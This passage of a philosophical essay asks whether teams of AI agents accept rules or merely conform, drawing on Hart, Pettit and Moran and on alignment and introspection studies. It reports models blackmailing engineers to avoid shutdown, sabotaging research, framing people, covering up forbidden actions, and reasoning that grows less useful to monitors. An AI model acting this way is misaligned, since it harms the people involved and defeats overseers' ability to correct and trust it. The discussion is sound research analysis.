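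In practice the two are hard to separate. A team that judges it wrong to release insecure software will still release it if it mistakenly believes the software is secure. Its moral judgment is sound and it acts on that judgment, but patients are still at risk. An agent that takes its obligations seriously therefore has reason to check the beliefs it acts on, which makes second-order judgment a means of meeting those obligations. Keshet, who denies that language models can make commitments, would say that no combination of them could satisfy List's requirements.

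### Ruled by a mistaken belief

An agent may follow its normative beliefs faithfully even when they are wrong. The release team might hold that it ought to believe a change is secure whenever a scanner finds no fault. It could apply this norm carefully, reopening its judgments only when the scanner raised an alarm. But it would seem strange to call this "right rule" if the scanner missed half the faults.

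The narrow version of orthonomy allows for this case, because it concerns whether an agent's conclusions govern what it goes on to believe, want and do, and the team's conclusions do. The team also still has second-order attitudes despite the mistake, just as a person who wrongly doubts her opinions still doubts them.

The broad version requires more, but not infallibility. Sayre-McCord and Smith require an autonomous agent's values to respond to the reasons it has, which they add can be misleading. Suppose one team adopted its norm because a respected laboratory had published excellent results for the scanner, and the laboratory later turns out to have made an error. The team was mistaken, but it was responding to good evidence, and it drops the norm when the correction appears. Another team, which started with the same false belief, is unresponsive to reasons because it keeps the norm after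 three break-ins that the scanner failed to predict.

A harder case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him makes things worse. Sayre-McCord and Smith argue that Huck acts freely, because he acts in response to evidence of the humanity he shares with Jim. They do not think he acts autonomously, because he acts against his own values. If he had turned Jim in out of conscience, his conduct would have matched his judgment, but he would have been governed by a belief he had every reason to give up.

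An assessor in the release team might do something similar on a smaller scale. It notices that a change stores passwords without encryption and correctly votes against it, although the scanner found nothing and under the team's norm it should accept the change. A closer match between judgment and conduct would have made this team worse, just as a stronger conscience would have made Huck worse.

The remedy is to make the norm open to review, so that the team treats the assessor's vote as evidence against the norm and not just as a breach of it. The reviewer would then need the power to reopen policies as well as judgments such as q. It would have to assess each policy against others that it provisionally accepted, and it could replace a sound policy with a bad one. A company might reasonably let the reviewer propose changes and leave the decision to its own staff. The team could then recognise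 that one of its norms was mistaken and still have to follow it until the staff agreed.

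## Written rules: conforming to a norm and accepting it

The rule-checker in design B makes the release team follow its written policy, even if no part of the team believes it should. The company could instead put the policy in the agents' instructions, or train the agents on the principles behind it. On most days the team would send out the same notices under all three arrangements. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how human groups can differ even when they behave alike, and his account helps show what to look for besides behavior.

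### Habits and rules

Everyone in an office may eat lunch at half past twelve out of habit. If one of them starts eating at two, nobody minds, and some may never have noticed the pattern. But if a church has a rule that men must bare their heads, a man who keeps his hat on can expect a rebuke.

Hart drew this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). As Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, he found three differences:

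- Members of a group criticise departures from a rule, but not from a mere habit.
- They regard this criticism as legitimate.
- They treat the rule as a common standard, whereas people can share a habit without being aware of it.

Hart used the term "internal point of view" for the attitude of someone who accepts a rule. Such a person follows the rule and criticises breaches of it, perhaps including her own, in words like "ought" and "wrong". People can also obey a rule without accepting it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only to avoid its penalties. An observer may also know a rule thoroughly without accepting it. Her report that a church requires men to take off their hats is what Hart called an external statement. A member who tells a visitor that he ought to take his hat off makes an internal one.

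People can accept a rule without thinking it morally right. Hart allows that they may do so out of self-interest, respect for tradition or a wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law only for their pay. Acceptance in this sense therefore need not include the normative belief that orthonomy requires. A judge may treat an eviction law as the standard for her rulings and still believe that the tenant in front of her ought to keep his home.

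The rule-checker in design B reacts to breaches, as a ticket barrier does, but it gives no agent a standard to apply. The author agent could draft the same forbidden notice every morning, and the checker would stop it each time without anyone treating the draft as a mistake the author should stop making.

A group can have rules that some of its members do not accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* explains that, for Hart, ordinary laws get their status from higher-order rules for recognising, changing and applying the law, and that officials accept these higher-order rules as worth following. Other people may obey only from fear. The release team might likewise have a rule that its author agent never thinks about, as long as the agents in charge of the policy treat it as a standard. In design B, however, the only equivalent of an official is a program that looks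 up votes.

### Compliance and commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, separates complying with a norm from being committed to it. He wants to know when people could hold an AI system responsible for what it does, and he begins with four cases:

| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to the norm | Moral agent, deserving praise | Accountable agent, at first sight deserving blame |
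| Not committed to the norm | Mere conformity, deserving no praise | Incompetent system, not accountable |

We cannot tell from a record of past compliance which row a system belongs in. Suppose a fault hides Assessor 2's vote from the rest of the release team, and a notice goes out for an insecure change. A committed team that learned of this would regard it as its own failure and try to prevent another, while a team without the commitment would carry on until an engineer repaired the fault.

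Commitment doesn't require compliance, since a person can be committed to fighting climate change and admit that she does too little. Fleig-Goldstein follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. Being prone to develop a tendency isn't enough for commitment, since someone who could easily become hooked on social media isn't thereby committed to using it.

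To detect commitments, Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing for what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to go on doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. Researchers choose a goal, make it harder or easier to achieve, and observe whether the system adapts. One vegan eats meat if a restaurant offers nothing else, another gives in only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. If B(x) is the set of conditions under which x fails, then

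x is more strongly committed than y if B(x) is a proper subset of B(y).

This does not rank every pair. If one vegan gives in to hunger and another to embarrassment at a dinner party, neither set contains the other.

The same method can distinguish a lapse from an exception. Two people might both eat meat on the island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking that the rule does not cover survival. Training in self-control might stop the first person but not the second, who doesn't think he is doing anything wrong. If the release team sent out insecure changes whenever a deadline was close, engineers could relax the deadline slightly and give the team a better way to check security. A team that had been lapsing should then improve, but one that believed urgent releases were exempt would continue to send out insecure changes.

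Fleig-Goldstein accepts that very simple things could pass his test. A toaster that fetched its own bread, and ordered more online when the bread ran out, would be committed to toasting, though far more weakly than people are committed to their ends. It would have no view about whether it ought to make toast. The test measures how firmly a system keeps to a norm, so a system can do well on it without the critical attitude that Hart thought essential. The two accounts are most useful together, because a system can easily voice criticism without keeping to the norm, and one that keeps to the norm without any critical attitude may only be well engineered.

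### Three ways to give a system a rule

A filter examines each output after the agents have produced it. Developers can add one without retraining any model, and it works even if the agents have bad reasons or none. Because it doesn't depend on their reasons, it does little to get the agents to accept the rule. A filter that is itself a language model might apply the rule with some judgment, but unless its findings affect what the other agents conclude, at most the filter accepts the rule.

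Developers can instead put a written specification in the agents' instructions. Each assessor in the release team would then read the policy before voting and could cite it as a reason for its vote. The safety document that helped the sepsis teams reached the agents this way. But an agent can treat such a document only as information about what the company wants, as an outside observer treats a church's customs.

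Training on principles changes the model itself, so that it tends to follow them even when nobody includes them in its instructions. An early and influential version was Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It worked as follows:

1. A model answers a request that someone has designed to draw out a harmful reply.
2. The researchers show the model a principle from a short written list, the "constitution", and ask it to criticise its answer by that principle.
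3. The model rewrites the answer, and may repeat the cycle with another principle.
4. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers.
5. A model then compares pairs of answers by the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in reinforcement learning.

In steps 2 and 3, a model criticises its own answer against a written standard, and Fleig-Goldstein likens the result to an internalised conscience. But Bai and colleagues trained the finished model on the rewritten answers, not the criticisms, so it could give the approved answer without criticising anything. They also found that many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, and that with their larger models, asking for a revision without a criticism worked nearly as well.

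OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, trained a model to reason about its rules. The model received a request together with the relevant part of a safety specification, reasoned about how the specification applied, and answered. A second model graded the results against the specification. OpenAI kept the good examples, deleted the specification from the requests, and trained the model on the reasoning and the answers. The model learned to recall the rules and reason from them when the request didn't include them. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the grader was given the specification and the answer but not the reasoning, so that the model would not learn to write reasoning just to get a better grade.

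Unlike a filter, deliberative alignment lets a rule serve as a reason. But a model that has learned from examples of citing rules will tend to cite them whether or not they determine its answer. Fleig-Goldstein also discusses the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that the usual training methods produce only "shallow alignment", in which a model learns to refuse certain requests and repeat certain phrases but cannot reason well when norms conflict. Attackers exploit this by setting one norm against another, such as honesty against avoiding harm.

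### What carries over to unlike situations

If a model has accepted a principle and not just learned a set of responses, its training should affect how it behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* with three fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and that it could blackmail an engineer. The other two gave it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.

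| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model about ten thousand examples of good conduct in nearly identical situations thus had only a small effect. The researchers produced the better examples by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, but was more likely to discuss why in the improved set.

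The advice set was the least like the test. In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and the model helped the user think it through but took no actions and faced no temptation itself. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which by then was a full statement of the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so the subject matter alone did not produce the improvement.

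Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

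Hart's distinction fits this contrast rather well. The close copies seem to have taught the model something like a habit, tied to a familiar setting. The advice taught it to apply a standard to other people's conduct, and its own conduct changed too. Holding oneself and others to the same standard is part of what Hart calls the internal point of view.

But there is a simpler explanation. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about disobedient machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, along with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Such training might change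 how a model expects an AI to behave without leading it to treat anything as a standard.

One result suggests that the trained models had not fully accepted the principles. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can answer a question about Claude with an external statement, as a visitor might describe a congregation's beliefs without sharing them, but it has to give its own view to answer a question about what it thinks.

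The improvements from the documents survived later reinforcement learning, at least in a small model. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and they do not expect the methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. By "reasoning" they mean the explanation the model gives to the user, not its private working. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized models from one company.

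Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly. But Lindsey was writing after AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Assuming that a principle has carried over to a new situation is unwise until someone has tested it there.

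### From one model to a team

These experiments tested single models, and a team of well-trained models may keep a rule better or worse than its members do. Suppose each agent breaks a rule in 3% of the cases in which it has the chance. If ten agents have the chance during a task, any one breach is enough, and their lapses are independent, the team breaks the rule in

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

of tasks. If a breach instead needs two particular agents to go along with it, the rate is 0.03² = 0.09%. Copies of one model tend to lapse in the same situations, however, and if they always lapsed together both figures would be 3%.

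A team can also break a rule that none of its agents has broken. The author agent might split a change into two parts that are secure separately but expose passwords when run together. Each assessor could apply the policy conscientiously to the part it received, and the team would still release an insecure product. More training on the principle of protecting customers would not help the assessors much, because none of them sees the danger.

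A rule does not become the team's own just because every member accepts it. Three assessors might each believe that insecure software is wrong, while the procedure that combines their votes gives this belief no effect. The rule is the team's only if the parts with authority over the team's judgments apply it to what the team as a whole does, as Hart's officials do for a legal system. Evidence that they do so has to come from tests on the team.

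### Four marks of acceptance

Four kinds of behaviour would help to distinguish a team that accepts a rule from one that merely conforms.

**Applying the rule to new cases.** Suppose the company starts sending unfinished changes to 500 customers as "previews". The checker in design B looks only for release notices, so it lets the previews through. A team that accepted the policy would ask whether previews expose customers to the same risk. It might reasonably decide that they don't, if the customers have volunteered and use no real data. The team shows acceptance by treating the policy as relevant to the question. Extending the behaviour to new cases is not enough to show acceptance, because habits also spread. For example, someone used to an early lunch may eat early on holiday.

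*Teaching Claude Why* provides evidence of this kind for single models. The sepsis study comes closest among the team experiments described so far, but its safety document was about the exact program the team was building, so the study did not test whether agents would extend a rule to cases its author had not foreseen.

**Giving the rule as a reason.** The team may cite its policy when it refuses a release, but the policy may not be why it refused. Engineers could check by amending the policy to permit the release and keeping everything else the same. If the team still refused and cited the policy, the policy was not its reason.

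A single model's written explanations are becoming a less complete guide to its thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Agents in a team, however, cannot read one another's internal states, so a consideration must appear in a message or shared record before it can persuade another agent. An observer can therefore follow more of a team's deliberation than of a single model's, although each vote may still have causes that the agent never mentions. None of the team experiments described above altered a rule to test whether agents acted for the reasons they gave.

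**Criticising its own past breaches.** Apologies are weak evidence that a system accepts a norm. Fleig-Goldstein cites research in which dogs that had done nothing wrong looked guilty because they expected a scolding, although owners often take that look to mean the dog knows it has done wrong. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another elephant. A system that apologises to everyone who complains is not responding to its own conduct. GPT-3 would sometimes agree with a user who insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, while GPT-4 kept to the right answer.

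A false accusation is therefore as informative as a true one. Engineers could tell the release team about a breach it committed, accuse it of one it did not commit, and report a breach by another company's team. If the team accepts its policy, it should correct its practice after the first report, contest the second with evidence from its record, and judge the third by the standard it applies to itself.

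How seriously we should take a breach depends on its cause. Fleig-Goldstein compares three drivers who miss a speed sign. We excuse the one who had to avoid a car that was passing dangerously, fine the one who was upset about work, and eventually take away the licence of the one who repeatedly misses signs because he is drunk. Likewise, we can infer little about the team's commitment from one insecure release caused by a hidden fault. If the team repeats the breach each time someone points it out, it probably lacks the commitment altogether.

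The trading-team experiment, in which agents audited their own and one another's conduct, comes closest to this mark. But the researchers planted the faults and asked the agents to find them, whereas a team that accepts a rule should sometimes report a breach without being asked. Hiding a breach is harder to interpret. The cover-ups Lindsey mentions suggest that a system can represent an action as one that others will object to, but Holmes's bad man can do that without accepting the rule. People who fully accept a rule also hide their breaches when they feel ashamed.

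**Proposing to revise the rule.** Hart did not think that accepting a rule requires proposing revisions to it, since people can accept a rule from tradition and never question it. He also allowed that someone might accept a rule while realising that it is morally objectionable, so someone can accept a rule and still propose changing it. Such a proposal is evidence of orthonomy in the broad sense, which requires an agent's norms to be responsive to reasons. But if the release team proposed changes only when the policy delayed a release, we would suspect that the team wanted to get rid of the policy.

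In *Teaching Claude Why*, the instructions that produced the best examples of reasoning described an agent that openly opposes rules it finds unjust and argues for changing them, but leaves the final decision to humans. Kutasov and colleagues measured whether the trained models behaved well, not whether they proposed sensible changes to rules. In Lopopolo's software project, agents proposed repairs to code that departed from the project's principles, which is different from proposing changes to the principles. The other team experiments described so far gave agents no rule to amend.

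### Rules that someone else wrote

One could object that the release policy remains the company's, however faithfully the team applies it, because the company wrote it. By the same reasoning, a constitution that a developer trains into a model would remain the developer's.

People do not invent most of their own norms either. Parents teach a child not to lie long before she can judge whether lying is wrong, and as an adult she may hold the norm as firmly as any she worked out for herself. Founders usually write a company's charter before it has any staff. Years later, directors who never met the founders reason from the charter, and we call its aims the company's. On Hart's account, accepting a rule depends on a person's present disposition to follow it and use it as a standard for criticism, however she acquired that disposition. Fleig-Goldstein makes the same point about reinforcement.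 He argues that if dogs are not moral agents, it is because their commitments are too weak, not because they learned them through rewards.

Still, how a model is taught can matter. Hess's point about commitments that outsiders force on a corporation is a stronger objection to retraining a model that already has settled principles than to its original training, when it may have had no principles to override.

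The comparison with upbringing is weakest where developers have more control than parents do. A child meets teachers, friends and books that her parents did not choose, and may come to reject what her parents taught her. Developers can test what a model has learned and retrain it until they are satisfied. The training that teaches a model a rule may also teach it to speak well of the rule, so its stated agreement is poor evidence that it accepts the rule.

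A better test of acceptance is whether the system will apply the rule to the people who wrote it. A woman whose mother taught her not to lie may refuse to lie on her mother's behalf. Suppose a manager asks the release team to list an insecure change as secure because an important customer is waiting. If the team had followed the policy only as a description of what the company wanted, it would treat the request as an update and have no reason to hesitate. If it accepted the policy, it would object that the request breaks the company's own rule. It could still let the company overrule it, as an employee can protest against an instruction and then carry it out.

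The manager might instead edit the policy file so that it permits the release. A team that then released the change without comment would not necessarily be merely conforming. It might accept a higher-order rule that it ought to follow whatever policy the company has properly adopted, just as officials who apply a new statute they would never have voted for accept the rule that makes the legislature's statutes law. Engineers could test for this by having someone without authority make the same edit. A team that accepted the higher-order rule would reject the altered file and ask who had changed it, while the checker in design B would enforce whatever the file contained.

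## Knowing one's own mind: observing, controlling and making up one's judgments

A team that objects to an altered policy file must know what its policy was, and a team that reopens q must know that it accepted q. A team can find this out by consulting its records, as an auditor would. People sometimes learn about themselves this way too. Townsend's *Groups with minds of their own making* gives the example of someone who learns from a psychoanalyst that she believes she caused her parents' divorce, although she would reject the idea if she considered it directly. But people usually don't need evidence about themselves to know what they think. If a friend asks a woman whether she thinks it will rain, she answers by thinking about the weather, perhaps after looking at the sky, rather than by checking whether she has packed an umbrella.

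### Pettit's maker's knowledge

Townsend finds three ways in Pettit's work for people to control their attitudes, none of which involves choosing a belief at will. The first is reasoning about propositions, which can reveal that two beliefs conflict. The second is research. Someone who has just moved to Austria can form beliefs about its politics by reading newspapers and talking to colleagues, but she will do this badly if she believes everything one outspoken neighbour tells her. The third is self-control, which people need when the other two fail. A woman who concludes that eating meat is wrong but keeps losing that conviction can remind herself of the arguments, shop only in meat-free stores and avoid meals with friends who eat meat.

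Groups can regulate themselves through reasoning, research and self-control. The release team reasons when a straw vote reveals a clash among its judgments, and does research when it orders a new security test. If it knew that deadlines swayed its votes, it could exercise self-control by hiding the release date from the assessors. *The self regulating mind* (2002), which Pettit wrote with Victoria McGeer, distinguishes such self-regulation from merely being well designed, as the table-top robot is.

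Pettit thinks that people who can regulate their attitudes gain a special knowledge of them, which he calls maker's knowledge. Someone who wants to make up her mind about a proposition gets clear about what it means, gathers the available data and lets the data determine whether she assents. If she assents and all goes well, she believes it. She doesn't have to study her own behaviour to find out what she believes, as someone with only observer's knowledge would.

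Pettit's *Making Up Your Mind* (2016) argues that the link between assent and belief comes from language, since people could not use language to communicate their beliefs unless they tended to believe what they carefully assented to. A person can therefore discover what she believes by seeing what she carefully assents to. She can also vouch for her beliefs to others, as a group can through a spokesperson. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because others can engage with them in this way.

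### The bystander

Townsend objects that Pettit leaves the agent a bystander to her own beliefs. On his account, the agent decides which propositions to consider and how carefully, but this only starts a process she does not control, and she has to wait and see which attitudes it produces.

Pettit's account, as Townsend reads it, has trouble with how people know their own beliefs. On this account, an engineer who has examined a bridge could reason that she has carefully assented to "the bridge is unsafe", that careful assent generally produces belief, and that she therefore probably believes the bridge is unsafe. But nobody who has just concluded that a bridge is unsafe needs this argument to know that she believes it. If the engineer did need it, we would suspect that she was somehow alienated from her own opinion.

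A gambler may understand that past spins of a roulette wheel don't affect the next one, but at the table, after a long run of red, black still seems more likely to her. She may need friends to keep her away from the casino, or even hypnotherapy. Townsend accepts Pettit's description of her but denies that she is a model for making up one's mind, because she turns to these techniques when she has failed to make up hers.

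The philosopher Richard Moran instead thinks of a person as the author of her beliefs. A woman who pinches herself causes a pain, but the pain still happens to her. Her belief that it is getting late, even if she reached it by thinking, is part of her thinking and not an effect she set out to produce. When she considers whether p is true and concludes that it is, she needs no further step to believe p.

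She still cannot believe whatever she likes, because her conclusion depends on what she takes the reasons to be, and she should give up the belief if those reasons fail. She knows what she believes much as someone writing a letter knows that she is writing one. Moran accepts that the link between conclusion and belief sometimes breaks, as it does for the gambler, and he regards such cases as alienation from one's own attitudes.

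### Groups that deliberate together

The objection is more serious for groups than for individuals. Members can influence a group's view by setting the agenda, choosing the procedure and voting, but then they have to look up the result. Townsend suspects that Pettit's model suits organised groups precisely because it misdescribes individuals. The model does not capture the sense in which a person's attitudes are up to her, and if Pettit corrects this, groups may no longer fit it.

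Townsend thinks that groups can nevertheless make up their minds in Moran's sense. For example, a couple deciding how much screen time to allow their child could each reach a figure and then bargain, or they could work out together which evidence matters, what standards to apply to it and what it supports. If they reason together and conclude that two hours a week is the most they should allow, they share that belief without having to do anything else.

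He thinks a straw vote does not qualify because the voters are deciding what the group's attitudes should be, and the group settles this by counting votes rather than by weighing reasons that bear on the question. The vote is not disqualified by the fact that individuals carry it out, since individuals carry out everything a group does.

Townsend borrows from the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid the idea that people who deliberate together are aware of the result as theirs. Two friends who conclude that Vienna has no good bagels know this as what "we" think, and until they agree, each feels some pressure to settle the matter. Townsend leaves open how much agreement a shared belief requires. If one dissenter is enough to prevent a shared belief, groups will have very few, but if a group can tolerate disagreement, we need to know how it avoids the discursive dilemma. He also leaves open whether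 a group deliberates when only some of its members take up the shared point of view.

### What Pettit can answer

Pettit could reply that Moran closes the gap between conclusion and belief partly by definition. Townsend says that someone whose attitude fails to match her judgment has not really settled the question. But at breakfast the gambler considers the evidence about roulette and reaches the right conclusion, just as a person without her weakness would. If what happens at the roulette table determines whether she has settled the question, she cannot be sure at breakfast that she has. Anyone who knows that her conclusions sometimes don't last has reason to watch herself. Groups often have this problem, as when the journal committee reached a clear conclusion about technical papers and then voted the old way.

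He could also say that Townsend describes only some votes correctly. An assessor that gives up q merely to make the team consistent is deciding what the team should hold, but one that votes according to whether it thinks the change is secure is answering a question about the world. The discussion before the second vote can even resemble the couple's, if the assessors pool their evidence and agree on what would count as secure. The team still counts votes at the end, but agreement among competent judges who have examined a question independently is some evidence about the answer.

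Pettit's best reply comes from his own account of authorisation. Once members have authorised a procedure, its result is the group's view, and the group does not have to wait for a belief to form. This is close to Moran's idea of authorship. The members can still fail to act on that view afterwards, as in the journal committee example.

So the two accounts describe different parts of the same activity. Moran better explains what an agent does when its judgment works normally, while Pettit better explains what it can do when its judgment has no effect. Pettit's procedures also deal with the discursive dilemma, which Townsend's proposal leaves unsolved.

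### Reading the log and settling the question

A critic that reads the release team's log is observing the team. An outside auditor with a copy of the log could report the team's view of q just as well, and neither would settle anything about q by reporting that view.

The reviewer in design C can do more, since it can make the assessors vote again. But this only influences the team's view, and the reviewer must still wait for the vote after reopening q, like the bystander in Townsend's objection. The assessors settle q when they consider whether the change is secure and their verdict enters the record. If the other agents act on the record, the team needs no further step to adopt the verdict. Design C therefore includes both kinds of self-knowledge, since the reviewer learns the team's view by reading the record and the assessors determine it by answering the question.

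An engineer could remove the second vote, so that the reviewer's conclusion about q immediately became the team's position. This would satisfy one part of Moran's condition by leaving no gap between the verdict and the attitude. But she could let a coin toss set the team's position just as directly. Moran also requires that the verdict answer a question about the world, rest on considerations that bear on that question, and remain open to change if those considerations change. A reviewer that rejects q because a test exposed customers' passwords meets this requirement. One that rejects q because that is the easiest way to remove a contradiction does not, even if the change really is insecure.

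Townsend would have a further doubt, because a single reviewer's deliberation is not shared. Authorisation can make the reviewer's verdict the team's position, but it cannot by itself make the team deliberate jointly. A team whose reviewer decides everything is close to Pettit's group under a dictator.

Engineers could test whether a team makes up its mind or only looks up its recorded vote by giving it new evidence and immediately asking whether it thinks the change is secure. A program that looked up the record would still answer yes, by two votes to one, however damning the evidence. A team that makes up its mind would answer by considering the software itself. Its answer would also have to change what its agents did next. If one agent read the evidence and answered no while the others kept working as if the change were secure, the answer would express only that agent's opinion.

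### Planting a thought in a language model

Whether the agents themselves have any access to their own states is a separate question, and researchers have begun to test it. A language model may describe its thoughts fluently because its training text is full of such descriptions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first released in 2025, therefore sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective:

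- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the model did not infer the state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered something about the state itself, and does not merely put the state into words.

To test these, Lindsey altered the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. He recorded the activations when a model was about to talk about some word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern associated with dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything.

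Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. It had to report the thought before mentioning the word, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. The injections did not make the model more inclined to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the reports.

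Most trials still failed. In one where the injected word was "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The result also depended on the model knowing what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Opus 4.1 is well behind today's best models, so these rates may be a poor guide to current systems.

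Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model could remember what it had intended to say. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said that the word was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said that it had intended it, and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the inserted answer had no such effect. The model was apparently checking an earlier internal state, as a grounded self-report requires. But Lindsey had created that state artificially, so the model's claim to have intended the word was false.

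A team that consults its log can make the same mistake. If someone inserts a judgment into the log, an agent that reads the log later may defend that judgment as the team's view and give reasons that nobody ever had.

### What the later experiments found

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open-weight models with 500 concepts and looked for the machinery responsible. The percentages for Google's Gemma 3 27B show why false alarms matter:

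| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before later training (base model) | about 40 | 42.3 |
| After later training | 10.8 | 0 |
| Same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8 | 7.3 |

The base model answered yes just as often without an injection, so its correct answers were not evidence that it could detect one. In another model, OLMo 3.1, the ability to detect injections first appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it only to imitate good answers did not produce this ability. Later training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse revealed much more of the ability, and a small learned adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the adjustment.

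The researchers found a two-stage mechanism inside Gemma. Some components respond to many kinds of disturbance, then suppress other components that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the injected concept depends largely on different components in later layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that open-weight models could often detect that something was wrong without identifying it. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came earlier in their answers than right ones. Such detection has limited use for self-correction, just as a person who feels that one of her opinions is mistaken, but cannot tell which, does not yet know what to reconsider.

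Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that a model's reports of injected concepts concern its own states. The original experiment could not show whether a model had detected altered activations or only something unusual, because both were present in exactly the same trials. The researchers therefore added trials in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models this way, because only Anthropic has access to their activations.

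Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study of whether models can identify which of two conflicting answers influences them more. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris but then read a text claiming that it is Rome. The original study measured the strength of each answer inside the model, sorted the results into three classes and asked the model to predict the class from examples. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that received only the models' initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. The models may likewise have based their predictions on the names, without any access to their own beliefs.

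Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in a strong sense requires more than privileged access, which is information about one's states that the input does not provide. A line of code could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The message would be accurate and would depend on the right cause, but the code would not represent the system's state as a state of the system. The mechanism in Gemma is more complicated, but it too could detect a change without representing it as a change in its own state. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate the fourth of his conditions.

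The wider evidence is also mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment it describes, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether they had produced a text at high or low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. They did no better than chance, and no better than when they judged other models' text.

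All these experiments test for something like observer's knowledge, in which a model detects a state it already has. Singh and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to the transparent method, on which one answers "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true. A model could fail every injection test and still answer a question about a bridge by weighing the evidence about it. To have made up its mind in Moran's sense, the model would also have to let its conclusion guide what it did next. An agent that declares a change insecure and then builds on it has not met that condition, even if it introspects well.

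### When the report and the choice have the same cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied the relation between what a model does and how it explains what it does. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. The character Gregor Samsa, for instance, might be choosing a washing machine. The value of a machine x to him was

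U(x) = p₁s₁(x) + p₂s₂(x) + … + p₅s₅(x)

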